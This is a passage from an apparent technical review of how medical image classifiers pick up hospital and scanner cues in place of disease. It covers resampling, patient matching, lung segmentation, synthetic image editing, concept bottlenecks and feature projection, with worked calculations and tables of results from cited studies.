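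Resampling the test set shows how much a finished model depends on the site. The model does not have to be retrained, so a hospital can test one it has bought. *MIMM-X* (2025) describes a correction for chest radiographs and other images. In its training data, 90% of the images in each class shared one value of an irrelevant attribute. One test set kept this link between attribute and class, one removed it and one inverted it. A model that scores as well on the inverted set as on the set that kept the link has not used the attribute.

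If the measure is the AUC and the cue is the site, the team may not need to draw a new test set. Randomly removing sick or healthy patients from a hospital changes how many pairs of sick and healthy patients come from each combination of hospitals, but on average it doesn't change how well the model ranks the remaining pairs. The team can therefore calculate the pooled AUC at any disease rate from the AUCs for each combination.

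Three of the four figures are known, at least roughly, for the joint pneumonia model of Zech and colleagues: 0.805 within Mount Sinai, 0.733 within the NIH, and 0.98 or more for a sick Mount Sinai patient against a healthy NIH patient. The fourth, for a sick NIH patient against a healthy Mount Sinai patient, is unknown. Those pairs were only 1.7% of the original test set, but they would be a quarter of a test set with equal numbers of patients and equal pneumonia rates at both hospitals. The AUC on such a set could be anywhere from about 0.63 to 0.88, depending on the fourth figure.

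### How many images to keep

Suppose a site has prevalence p and the team wants prevalence q. The odds of disease at the site are p/(1 − p). If the team keeps all the healthy images and a random share k of the diseased ones, the odds become k × p/(1 − p). Setting this equal to the target odds, q/(1 − q), gives the share to keep when the prevalence has to come down:

share of diseased images to keep = [q/(1 − q)] / [p/(1 − p)]

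To raise the prevalence, the team keeps all the diseased images and discards healthy ones, and the fraction is the other way up:

share of healthy images to keep = [p/(1 − p)] / [q/(1 − q)]

A target prevalence of 5% means odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.0526. Mount Sinai's prevalence of 34.2% means odds of 0.52, so the team keeps 0.0526/0.52 of the pneumonia images there, about 10%. The NIH's prevalence of 1.2% means odds of 0.0122, so the team keeps 0.0122/0.0526 of the NIH images without pneumonia, about 23%. Applying the formulas to all of Zech and colleagues' images from the two hospitals gives these counts.

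| | Pneumonia, before | Pneumonia, after | No pneumonia, before | No pneumonia, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 14,515 | 1,467 | 27,881 | 27,881 |
| NIH | 1,353 | 1,353 | 110,767 | 25,707 |

The team loses 63% of the images and 82% of the pneumonia cases. In the test set, cases would fall from about 3,130 to 555. At an AUC of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval given by the Hanley and McNeil formula would then widen from ±0.010 to about ±0.022.

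A higher target prevalence keeps more pneumonia images. At 34.2%, the team would keep all of them but discard almost 98% of the healthy NIH images. Mount Sinai would then supply more than 90% of the test set, and only about 16% of the pairs would compare patients from different hospitals, so the team would learn little about the effect of site. At 5%, the two hospitals supply nearly equal numbers of images, and half the pairs compare patients from different hospitals.

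Discarding images does more harm in training, because the model learns from fewer patients. Adding a second hospital's radiographs lowered worst-group accuracy in 43% of the cases that Compton and colleagues tested, but in 51% when they cut the combined set to the original set's size. Surplus healthy images can also help a network learn the disease, up to a point. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) describes an experiment with tissue images in which one hospital supplied 90% of the rare class and 10% of the common one. Average accuracy over the four combinations of class and hospital rose as the researchers added images of the common class, then fell when the imbalance became severe.

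Because the team discards images at random, it should also repeat the draw several times and report how much the results vary.

### The engineered pneumonia cohorts

Zech and colleagues used resampling to test whether their networks relied on the difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals. They drew five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. Every cohort had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, equal for men and women, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the two hospitals varied. They trained a network on each cohort and tested it on held-out patients from both hospitals and on the Indiana radiographs.

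| Cohort | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC from ranking by hospital alone | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH severe | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 (0.591–0.775) |
| NIH mild | 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 (0.616–0.790) |
| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 (0.645–0.819) |
| Mount Sinai mild | 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 (0.548–0.752) |
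| Mount Sinai severe | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 (0.552–0.730) |

The fourth column is calculated from the cohort design. In a mild cohort, the hospital with more pneumonia has 90% of the sick patients and 47.9% of the healthy ones. Ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.5 + (0.900 − 0.479)/2, or 0.71. In a severe cohort, the shares are 99% and 47.4%, which gives an AUC of 0.76.

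The internal AUC is lowest when the cohort is balanced and rises as pneumonia becomes more concentrated at either site. The internal test sets must have had the same imbalance as the training sets, because a network trained to associate the NIH with pneumonia would have done badly on the original test patients, whose pneumonia cases came mostly from Mount Sinai. The rise therefore shows how much the shortcut helps when site and disease are linked in the same way in the training and test data.

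The NIH cohorts provide clearer evidence than the Mount Sinai cohorts that the networks learned the site. Even the networks that Zech and colleagues trained at a single hospital tended to give Mount Sinai patients higher scores, perhaps because those patients were sicker. That tendency would raise the AUC in the Mount Sinai cohorts even if the networks had not learned that disease rates differed between the hospitals. It would lower the AUC in the NIH cohorts, yet the AUC there rose by 0.11.

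At Indiana, the networks trained on the four unbalanced cohorts all scored lower than the one trained on the balanced cohort, and those trained on the severely unbalanced cohorts scored lower than those trained on the mildly unbalanced ones. This is what we would expect if the shortcut does harm at a new hospital, but all five scores depend on the same 39 pneumonia cases. Zech and colleagues' significance tests compare each network's internal score with its Indiana score, not the Indiana scores with each other. If the errors in two Indiana scores had a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval for their difference would extend about 0.09 either side. The largest difference, between 0.732 and 0.641, is 0.091, which is about the same size as that margin.

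The balanced network also did worse at Indiana than the joint model, which scored 0.815 after training on the full, very unbalanced data. Each cohort had 1,000 pneumonia cases, while the full collections had 15,868. The intervals overlap, but the comparison suggests that the additional data may have improved performance at Indiana more than removing the link did.

### Matching patients in the hip fracture study

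When the suspected cues include age, scanner, department and a dozen other variables, hardly any two patients share the same combination, so a team can't equalize the disease rate across groups. Badgeley and colleagues instead matched patients one by one in the test set, leaving the trained classifier unchanged. They measured how different each patient with a fracture was from each patient without one by averaging the differences over all the chosen variables. For each fracture image, they took the most similar image without a fracture, using no image twice. They repeated this with longer and longer lists of variables.

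| Test set | Images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All test images | 5,970 | 0.78 |
| Healthy images chosen at random | 416 | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 405 | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 416 | 0.67 |
| Also matched on hospital variables such as scanner, department and order priority | 411 | 0.52 |

Every test set contained the same 207 fracture images. The random selection served as a control, showing that the smaller test set and the higher fracture rate (50% instead of 3%) did not lower the AUC. A team that had balanced only age and sex, as earlier studies had, would have concluded that the detector was sound.

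The last two steps don't cleanly separate the effect of the patients from the effect of the hospital. When Badgeley and colleagues matched patients on pain and falls, this also equalized the odds of fracture on the two most-used scanners, probably because hospitals send patients with different symptoms to different departments. Matching may also make the images themselves harder to classify, because patients without a fracture who had fallen and whose doctors had asked for an urgent image may have had other hip problems that look more like a fracture.

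The final AUC of 0.52 (95% interval 0.46 to 0.58) is still striking. The hospital variables alone predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve the prediction.

However, this was an unusually weak image classifier. Badgeley and colleagues took a network trained on everyday photographs, reduced its 2,048 features to ten summary numbers per radiograph, and fitted a logistic regression to those ten. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten. The classifier had little chance of detecting a thin fracture line, so its collapse in performance is little evidence about networks trained directly on radiographs.

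The other group's hip fracture model, which kept its AUC of 0.99 after matching, is one such network. Its developers had twice as many training images, cropped them to the hip joint and kept them at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels instead of 299 by 299. Badgeley and colleagues suggest the cropping may have made the model less sensitive to cues outside the joint.

### Varying the link between hospital and tissue class

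Pathologists' slides suit this kind of experiment because researchers can cut each slide into thousands of small patches and still have enough after discarding most of them. Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, used lymph node slides from two Dutch hospitals to test nine pathology foundation models. They built four training sets of 30,000 patches, half of them tumour and half normal tissue. Across the four sets, the first hospital supplied 50%, 67%, 83% and 100% of the tumour patches, and the second supplied the rest. The test set was always the reverse of the last mix, with tumour patches only from the second hospital and normal patches only from the first.

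A simple classifier trained on the models' features was more than 90% accurate when the models had been trained on the balanced mix. Accuracy was clearly lower with the 83/17 mix, and with the 100/0 mix it fell below the 50% expected from guessing. Adjusting the slides' colours beforehand raised accuracy for the unbalanced mixes, but not to the level of the balanced one.

The drop at 100/0 is the least informative because the hospital matches the label perfectly, as in the early COVID-19 collections. The intermediate mixes are a fairer test. At 83/17, the odds of tumour are 25 times higher at one hospital than at the other. A link of this strength is realistic, since the original pneumonia data had a 43-fold difference between Mount Sinai and the NIH.

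Newer foundation models held up slightly better on the intermediate mixes, although the hospital was easier to identify from their features. How well a model's features reveal the site is therefore a poor guide to whether a classifier uses that information. De Jong and colleagues traced the errors of such classifiers to images of other cancer types from the same medical centre.

Kömen and a larger team extended this work in 2025 with PathoROB, a public benchmark covering 20 foundation models. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that the models' robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. A score of 1 means that the images whose features are closest to those of a given image match its tissue and not its centre. Combining stain normalization with a statistical correction of the features did not eliminate the drops in performance between centres.

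Resampling has produced similar failures in breast MRI, but only for some cues. *SpurBreast* (2025) reports that when the scanner's magnetic field strength matched the label, networks were almost perfect in training and validation but about 50% accurate on test images without that link. Linking the label to the vertical position of the image had the same effect. Linking it to other attributes in the same way caused little or no loss of accuracy, which suggests that a model doesn't always learn a shortcut when the data contains one.

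### Measuring the strength of the link

Recent pathology studies put Cramér's V on the horizontal axis. It runs from 0, when class and centre are unrelated, to 1, when each determines the other:

V = √[χ² / (M × m)]

Here M is the number of images, and χ² measures how far the counts for each combination of class and centre are from those expected if class and centre were unrelated. m is one less than the smaller of the number of classes and the number of centres. With two centres of equal size and equal numbers of diseased and healthy images, V is the difference in disease prevalence between the centres. The four mixes of Kömen and colleagues have V values of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1.

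V is misleadingly low when the disease is rare. In the severe pneumonia cohorts, 99% of the cases came from one hospital, yet V is only 0.22. It could not have exceeded 0.23, because most of that hospital's patients were healthy too. The ratio of the odds of disease at the two sites is a better measure for rare diseases, and is about 110 in the severe cohorts and 10 in the mild ones.

Researchers also need a way to summarise the curve. PathoROB averages the percentage drop in accuracy, but a drop from 0.60 to 0.50 and one from 0.95 to 0.79 are both about 17%. The first leaves the classifier guessing and the second does not. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, therefore divide the change by the accuracy that the classifier had above chance:

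g(V) = [accuracy at V − accuracy at 0] / [accuracy at 0 − chance]

For the two examples, g is −100% and −35%. They then averaged g from V = 0 to V = 1. They applied this method to four models that turn a whole slide into a single set of features, using 1,000 prostate biopsies from a Dutch and a Swedish centre. They trained classifiers at 11 strengths of the link between site and disease, and tested each on a balanced set of biopsies from the same two centres and on 324 biopsies from PAR, a Middle Eastern collection.

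| Model | Average change, same two centres | Average change, PAR |
|---|---|---|
| MOOZY | −6.5% | +4.8% |
| PRISM | −7.8% | −8.3% |
| TITAN | −18.9% | −12.6% |
| Prov-GigaPath | −24.5% | −10.7% |

This design is valuable because it combines resampling with an external test. TITAN and Prov-GigaPath lost the most performance on both sets, but the losses at the known centres did not closely predict those on PAR. Prov-GigaPath's balanced accuracy on PAR was only 0.548 even without a link between site and disease, so it could hardly fall further. Grisi and colleagues treat the test at the known centres as the better measure of the shortcut, because the outside score also depends on how well the classifier transfers to new slides in general.

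Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, used the curve to judge ComBat, a correction that estimates how each centre shifts and stretches the features and removes those differences. They trained classifiers on whole slides at five strengths of the link, with ten random draws for each, and tested them on slides without a link. The score was the area under the curve of balanced accuracy against V. ComBat lowered this score in 34 of 48 combinations of foundation model, classifier and dataset. Across all 48, the average change was a loss of 0.63 percentage points, and individual changes ranged from a gain of 7.8 points to a loss of 8.5.

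That area reflects both general accuracy and resistance to the shortcut. A classifier with a balanced accuracy of 0.65 at every strength has the same area as one whose balanced accuracy falls in a straight line from 0.90 to 0.40. ComBat could therefore have made the classifiers less dependent on the centre and still lowered their scores by removing useful information about the tissue. A team testing a correction should show the whole curve with and without it, and report the accuracy at V = 0 separately.

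The slide counts also limit what this study can show. One of the four datasets had only 39 slides of the rarer breast cancer type, 18 from one centre and 21 from the other. At V = 1, the training set can include slides of that type from only one centre. Carretero and colleagues acknowledge that the design restricts the number of training slides.

### Cues and sites that resampling misses

A team can only balance variables that somebody recorded. Zech and colleagues, for example, noticed the difference between Mount Sinai's scanners only afterwards, and equalizing the two hospitals' pneumonia rates would not have stopped a model from using it. Randomly discarding 90% of Mount Sinai's pneumonia cases would divide the odds of pneumonia by the same factor on the wards and in the emergency department, so the odds on the wards would still be about 1.4 times those in the emergency department. Mount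 Sinai's looser rule for labelling pneumonia would also remain.

The method fails completely when a site has only sick or only healthy patients, and it also has problems when nearly all of a site's patients are one or the other. In *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022) developed a way to draw a balanced test set when the cue is a continuous variable such as age. Their procedure repeatedly removes participants, preferentially those whose combination of cue and outcome is overrepresented. When cue and outcome are too closely linked, it selects nearly the same few people every time, so repeating the draw adds no information. Chyzhyk and colleagues advise checking how much the test sets overlap.

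Taking a balanced test set out of unbalanced data also makes the remaining training data more unbalanced. Suppose one hospital has 90 sick and 10 healthy patients and another has 10 sick and 90 healthy. The odds of disease then differ 81-fold between the hospitals. If the team sets aside five sick and five healthy patients from each hospital for testing, the odds among the remaining patients differ 289-fold. A model trained on those patients may rely on the site more than one trained on all the data would. To avoid this, the team can choose the test patients first and then resample the others so that site and disease are linked as strongly as it wants to study.

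## Removing a named cue from the image or from the model's concepts

A developer who knows the cue can try to remove it instead of resampling the data. This can mean covering the cue in the image, editing the training images so that the cue no longer predicts the disease, or restricting what the model can use to reach a diagnosis. There is little evidence from outside hospitals that these corrections work.

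### Covering markers and text

The simplest correction is to cover the laterality marker and any printed text with a black box. This removes a site shortcut only if the rest of the image doesn't reveal the hospital, and Dack and Dai found that in chest radiographs the rest of the image usually does reveal it.

Partly hiding the hospital helps less than one might expect. Suppose half the images in a pool come from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, where Zech and colleagues recorded pneumonia rates of 34.2% and 1.2%. If a network correctly identifies the hospital 90% of the time from what the mask leaves visible, 30.9% of the images it assigns to Mount Sinai have pneumonia (0.9 × 34.2% + 0.1 × 1.2%), against 4.5% of those it assigns to the NIH.

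| Hospital guessed correctly | Pneumonia rate if the guess is Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate if the guess is NIH | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 34.2% | 1.2% | 43 |
| 99% | 33.9% | 1.5% | 33 |
| 90% | 30.9% | 4.5% | 9.5 |
| 75% | 26.0% | 9.5% | 3.4 |
| 50% (chance) | 17.7% | 17.7% | 1 |

Even a mask that lowers site recognition from 99% to 75% leaves a cue that more than triples the odds of pneumonia.

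### Evening out contrast and shape

In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) measured how much of the signature lies outside the lungs. They trained AlexNet, an older image network, to tell four collections apart: the NIH images, CheXpert, a set of children's radiographs and the GitHub COVID-19 collection. They shrank each image to 360 pixels on its shorter side, then blacked out a central square 300 pixels wide, which hid most of the lungs. The AUC was at least 0.92 for every pair of collections.

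They then tried to remove two obvious cues. They evened out local contrast, because the CheXpert images looked harsher than the others, and trimmed the top and bottom of the images so that their shape would reveal less. With these changes and a slightly smaller black square, the network could still tell every pair of collections apart, with a lowest AUC of 0.92. It made more mistakes when it had to name the collection, correctly identifying 83% of the NIH images, compared with 93% before.

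Bassi and Attux (2022), in *Covid-19 detection using chest X-rays*, object that experiments that hide the lungs prove less than they seem to, because a network with only the background to learn from may pick up tiny differences that a diagnostic network would ignore. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the background is safe to leave in.

Maguolo and Nanni's other experiment shows how a test can mislead when only its negative images are external. With the lungs still covered, they trained the network to separate COVID-19 images from the rest, then tested it on negative images from a collection they had left out of training. A fair test should give an AUC of about 0.5. The AUC was 0.68 when they held out the NIH images, 0.62 for CheXpert, and 0.36 or 0.42 for the children's set, depending on how they split the COVID-19 images. The positive images in training and testing still came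 from the same GitHub collection, so a detector could reach 0.68 on such a test without using any information from the lungs.

### Keeping only the lungs

Lung segmentation removes more of the image than covering markers does. A separate network, usually of a type called U-Net, learns from hand-drawn outlines to label each pixel as lung or not lung, and the developer blacks out everything outside the lungs. *Unveiling COVID-19 from Chest X-ray with deep learning* (2020) recommends this because it removes both text and medical devices. *COVID-19 Detection on Chest X-ray and CT Scan*, a review of the 100 most cited papers on COVID-19 detectors, found that only 25 had used it.

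Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, measured how lung segmentation affected site recognition as well as diagnosis. Using 2,678 radiographs from eight sources, they trained networks on whole images and on segmented ones. The table gives F1 scores (1 is perfect).

| Task | Whole image | Lungs only |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the source | 0.93 | 0.78 |
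| Detecting COVID-19 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Detecting other pneumonia | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Segmentation hid part of the signature, but the networks could still recognise one source, a competition dataset that supplied most of the normal images, with an F1 score of 0.91. The drop in COVID-19 detection could mean that the whole-image networks had used a shortcut or that segmentation had cut away useful signs of disease, and we can't tell which from an internal test. Arias-Londoño, Gómez-García and Moro-Velázquez (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence applied to chest X-Ray images*, found the same ordering in a far larger collection of over 79,500 images. Of their three ways of preparing the images, the one with lung segmentation had the lowest accuracy, 91.5%, though they considered it the most explainable.

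Teixeira and colleagues also trained a detector on COVID-19 images from the GitHub collection and tested it on those from two other collections, then did the reverse. The AUC was 0.90, but they ran this test only on segmented images, so there is no score from an uncorrected detector to compare it with. The competition dataset also supplied negatives for both training and testing.

An image of just the lungs can still reveal its source. Contrast and sharpness are the same inside the lungs as outside, and Dack and Dai could usually identify the collection from organ outlines alone. The outline may even reveal the diagnosis. *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients* notes that pneumonia blurs the edge of the lung, so segmentation may fail more often in sick patients. The paper compared lung-shaped masks with plain rectangles on the Valencia images and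 found no significant difference, which eases this concern only for that collection.

Segmentation can also hide disease. Bassi and Attux trained their U-Net partly on outlines that leave out the part of the lung behind the heart, so pneumonia there would disappear from the image. When the diagnosis is an enlarged heart, a mask that keeps only the lungs removes the organ being assessed.

### Lung masks under a reversed link

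Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) ran a stricter test in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They trained networks on a mix of PadChest and NIH radiographs to detect an enlarged heart. In the training set, 90% of the sick patients came from PadChest, while in the test set, 90% came from the NIH. To remove site cues near the edges, they randomly shuffled the pixels outside a central circle in each training image. They left the test images whole.

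| Training | AUC, site link reversed at test | AUC, no site link in training or test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| On masked images | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Penalty for features that change when the edges are shuffled | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Penalty for sensitivity to pixels outside the circle | 0.74 | 0.94 |

Masking recovered about 30% of the loss, (0.77 − 0.70)/(0.93 − 0.70), and its results varied widely across ten training runs (standard deviation 0.09). The 30% may overstate what a developer with only the training hospitals' data could achieve, because Viviano and colleagues chose settings and stopping points on validation images in which the link was already reversed, and that developer wouldn't have such images.

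A repeat of the experiment on pneumonia used the AP or PA view as the cue and boxes drawn around the diseased areas as the masks. With the link between view and pneumonia reversed, masked training raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.56. Without any link, and so with no shortcut to remove, it lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. A team should therefore also test a mask on data without the suspected link.

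Models with better heatmaps did not reliably score higher. In the enlarged-heart experiment, the network trained on masked images relied on the shoulders more than the ordinary network did, but scored higher. This weakens a common argument for segmentation, which Teixeira and colleagues also make, that a heatmap centred on the lungs shows that a model is more trustworthy.

### Lung segmentation at outside hospitals

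Bassi and Attux directly compared a model with and without lung segmentation, which most segmentation studies don't do. They trained a DenseNet-201 to distinguish healthy lungs, pneumonia and COVID-19, once on whole images and once with a U-Net in front that removed everything but the lungs. The COVID-19 training images came from the GitHub collection and the others from the NIH and two smaller collections. They tested on 50 COVID-19 images from a hospital in Hannover, which they had kept out of training, and 50 healthy and 50 pneumonia images from CheXpert.

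| | Whole image | Lungs only |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.906 | 0.917 |
| Correct, healthy | 43 of 50 | 38 of 50 |
| Correct, pneumonia | 24 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| Correct, COVID-19 | 44 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Correct overall | 111 of 150 (74.0%) | 118 of 150 (78.7%) |

Bassi and Attux conclude that segmentation improves generalization, but a difference of seven images is too little evidence for that. The table doesn't show which images the networks disagreed on, but even the case most favourable to segmentation (12 images that only the network with segmentation got right and 5 that only the other did) gives a p-value of about 0.14.

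The test isn't fully external either. The researchers monitored training with other images from Hannover and CheXpert, so those sources were part of the tuning. Source also still matched diagnosis in the test set, where every COVID-19 image came from Germany and every other image came from California.

Bassi later moved the mask from the image into the training. Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, introduced ISNet, which computes a heatmap for each training image and penalizes any influence from outside the lungs:

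loss = (1 − P) × classification loss + P × background influence

P, which is between 0 and 1, sets the penalty's weight. The finished model needs no mask, so a hospital can run it like any other classifier. In *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024) sped up the training and tested COVID-19 detectors on radiographs from hospitals and cities that had supplied no training images. They report that their detectors scored higher on these radiographs than several competing designs. They write that in the original ISNet experiments, the only other method that consistently kept the background from influencing the decision was segmenting the image first, which was less accurate. The results from outside hospitals are evidence for the penalty, but a penalty on the background can't remove contrast or sharpness cues within the lungs.

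### Editing the training images

A developer can also leave the cue visible and add disease to disease-free images. If a network is given the same radiograph with and without pneumonia, the marker, ribs and scanner are the same in both, so only the pneumonia can explain the difference in label. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents an editor that adds disease from a written instruction such as "right upper lobe mass". The editor adds random noise to a real radiograph, then removes the noise step by step, guided by the text. The network that removes the noise comes from RoentGen, an image generator trained on MIMIC-CXR.

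Cooke and colleagues studied other disease as the cue, rather than the hospital. Sick patients often have several findings at once, so a network may raise its score for pneumonia because the heart is enlarged. The researchers added single findings to normal radiographs to test four existing models. In all four, adding one finding changed the scores for the others.

Two radiologists judged 745 of 800 edited images realistic, but they had seen no real images for comparison, a limitation noted in the preprint. In the journal version, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) mixed in real follow-up radiographs, and the readers accepted 487 of 504 edited ones. However, the editor also enlarged the heart in 92% of the images where it was supposed to add fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of those where it was supposed to add something else.

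The researchers then trained a DenseNet-121 on 65,315 real NIH radiographs and 136,000 synthetic ones. They compared it with a publicly available DenseNet-121 trained only on NIH images. Neither model was trained on real images from CheXpert or PadChest, so tests on those datasets are external. Each cell gives the AUC of the public network, followed by the AUC of the network trained with edited images.

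| Finding | NIH (internal) | CheXpert | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907, 0.950 | 0.734, 0.798 | 0.890, 0.907 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.766, 0.901 | 0.702, 0.762 | 0.762, 0.796 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.862, 0.909 | 0.822, 0.851 | 0.832, 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678, 0.746 | 0.525, 0.549 | 0.664, 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820, 0.922 | Not recorded | 0.784, 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810, 0.854 | 0.565, 0.578 | 0.841, 0.833 |

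The new network scored higher in 10 of the 11 external comparisons, with an average gain of about 0.04 on CheXpert and 0.03 on PadChest. For pneumonia, the gains were small, and on CheXpert both networks did little better than guessing.

It is less clear that removing shortcuts produced these gains. The average gain was larger on the NIH images, at 0.07, even though removing a cue that works at the training hospital should bring little benefit there. Part of that gain may come from tuning, because Cooke and colleagues chose their training settings by scoring small trial models on the full NIH collection, including images they later used for testing. The public network also isn't a matched control. Its developers used different settings and a different split of the data, and it didn't benefit from what RoentGen had learned from Boston radiographs. A fairer control would be the same network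 trained on the same real images plus an equal number of synthetic images that don't break any links between findings.

When the researchers repeated their editing test on the new network, it still overestimated pneumonia when they added a lung mass, and still overestimated an enlarged heart when they added fluid in the lungs. The edited images had also introduced a new error. Each had one requested finding, so the network tended to underestimate a finding when another was present. This matters because patients with two diseases are common in hospitals.

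Nobody has yet used RoentMod against a site shortcut. In principle, a developer could use it to add pneumonia to healthy NIH radiographs until pneumonia was as common in the NIH images as in Mount Sinai's. But RoentMod's edits would leave traces in those images, and a model could learn to use these traces as a new shortcut.

### Diagnosing from named findings

A concept bottleneck leaves the image alone and limits what the diagnosis can depend on. The model first scores a list of named findings, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?", and then computes the diagnosis from those scores only. If x is the list of numbers with which a network describes the image, then:

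score for finding c = σ(w_c · x)

score for the diagnosis = sum over all findings c of a_c × (score for finding c)

Here w_c is a set of weights learned for finding c, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a_c is how much the finding counts for or against the diagnosis. The list has no entry for "image from Mount Sinai", so the hospital can affect the diagnosis only by changing the scores for the findings.

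*A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a model, KnoBo, for chest radiographs and photographs of skin lesions. A language model generated 150 yes-or-no questions for each kind of image from medical articles in the PubMed database. For radiographs, another language model extracted answers to the questions from the written reports in MIMIC-CXR, and these answers were the labels used to train the finding scores. A further penalty discouraged weights a_c whose sign contradicted medical knowledge, such as a weight that made an opaque lung count as evidence of health.

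The researchers tested KnoBo on ten confounded datasets, five for each kind of image, and ten unconfounded datasets with ordinary random splits. In each confounded dataset, all the training images of one class came from one group and all those of the other class came from another, and the test set swapped the groups. The groups differed in sex, age, race, position, skin colour, body site or source. In the radiograph dataset confounded by source, the task was to tell a collapsed area of lung from fluid around the lung, with one condition from the NIH and the other from CheXpert. The table gives the accuracy for radiographs, in percent.

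| Model | Source link kept | Source link reversed | Average of five, link kept | Average of five, link reversed | Random splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network trained | 99.9 | 0.1 | 96.7 | 17.0 | 70.2 |
| Only a last layer trained | 99.6 | 6.8 | 95.2 | 30.7 | 73.8 |
| Trained on the findings, no bottleneck | 95.0 | 31.8 | 86.9 | 55.1 | 67.0 |
| Bottleneck plus an unrestricted part | 99.6 | 8.2 | 95.2 | 30.6 | 74.7 |
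| KnoBo | 91.6 | 52.3 | 89.7 | 58.8 | 73.1 |

The uncorrected network sorted the images by source and got nearly every reversed case wrong. KnoBo raised accuracy on these cases from 0.1% to 52.3%, but guessing would get about 50% with two equally common classes. KnoBo still used the source, because otherwise it would have scored about the same in both columns. The average of the two columns is a better measure of what it learned about disease, since it equals the accuracy on a test set where each class comes equally from both sources. That average is 72.0% for KnoBo and 50.0% for the uncorrected network.

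Source and label matched perfectly in these training sets. DeGrave and colleagues argued that only outside knowledge or extra images can help in that situation, and KnoBo had both, from the medical articles and a third hospital's reports. Much of the benefit on radiographs seems to come from the reports, because a network trained on the same finding labels but without the bottleneck averaged 55.1% on the reversed sets, not far below KnoBo's 58.8%. The bottleneck still mattered, because nearly all the protection disappeared when the researchers let an unrestricted part of the network contribute to the diagnosis.

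In the skin lesion data confounded by hospital, one class came from Barcelona and the other from Vienna. After this pairing was reversed, KnoBo was right 77.5% of the time and the uncorrected network 10.0%. KnoBo did worse on the ordinary skin datasets, where it averaged 78.1% and the uncorrected network 84.3%.

This evidence all comes from reversed-correlation and internal tests. Yang and colleagues did not test the finished diagnostic models at a hospital that had supplied no training data. The finding scores could fail at such a hospital, because a network may learn to answer "Is there ground-glass opacity?" from the scanner's contrast. Two medical students rated a sample of the radiograph questions as highly relevant (3.7 out of 4) but less easy to check on an image (2.8).

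### Deleting a direction from the model's features

Concept removal works the other way round. Instead of listing what the model may use, the developer deletes one thing it may not. Let h be the list of numbers that a layer of the network produces for an image, and v the direction in which those numbers move when the cue, say a marker, is present. The developer can estimate v by subtracting the average h of images without the marker from the average h of images with it. The correction then subtracts the part of h that lies along v:

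h′ = h − [(h · v) / (v · v)] × v

If h is (2, 1) and v is (1, 1), then h · v is 3, v · v is 2, and h′ is (2, 1) − 1.5 × (1, 1), or (0.5, −0.5). The dot product of h′ and v is zero, so h′ has no component along v.

When the diagnostic score is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights w, the correction changes it by −(w · v)(h · v)/(v · v). If every image from a new hospital has the same amount of the cue, this change may correct the cut-off there but can't change the AUC. The AUC can improve only if the cue varies between patients, as a portable-machine label does.

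The weak point is the estimate of v. If images with the marker also come from sicker patients, the difference between the two averages reflects both disease and the marker, so the correction removes information about both. Suppose the direction that separates sick from healthy patients has a cosine of 0.8 with v. The projection then shrinks the distance between the two groups to √(1 − 0.8²), or 60%, of its original value. Comparing the same radiographs with and without the marker painted out gives a cleaner estimate of v. Even then, the projection removes only one direction for one cue, and a site signature spread over the whole image may require removing many directions.

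As of 2026, no external test of this projection on medical images has been found. The closest recent evidence is Carretero and colleagues' reversed-correlation test, in which the ComBat correction lowered most of the scores.

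## Training the model to ignore the cue

A developer can also leave the images alone and change the training so that the network gains little or nothing by using the cue. Most such methods need the cue recorded for each training image, such as whether a radiograph is an AP or a PA view. Some have improved results at an outside hospital, while others closed the gap between internal and external scores only by making the model worse.

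### Reweighting, matching and supplying the cue

In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020) compared four corrections for one cue, whether the X-ray was taken back to front (PA) or front to back (AP). They trained pneumonia detectors on CheXpert, where 3.9% of PA images and 2.1% of AP images carry a pneumonia label. Sicker patients usually get AP views, so a network that had learned to associate PA views with pneumonia could do worse at another hospital.

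The first correction, reweighting, gives each training image a weight that depends on its label y and its view v:

weight = P(y) / P(y | v)

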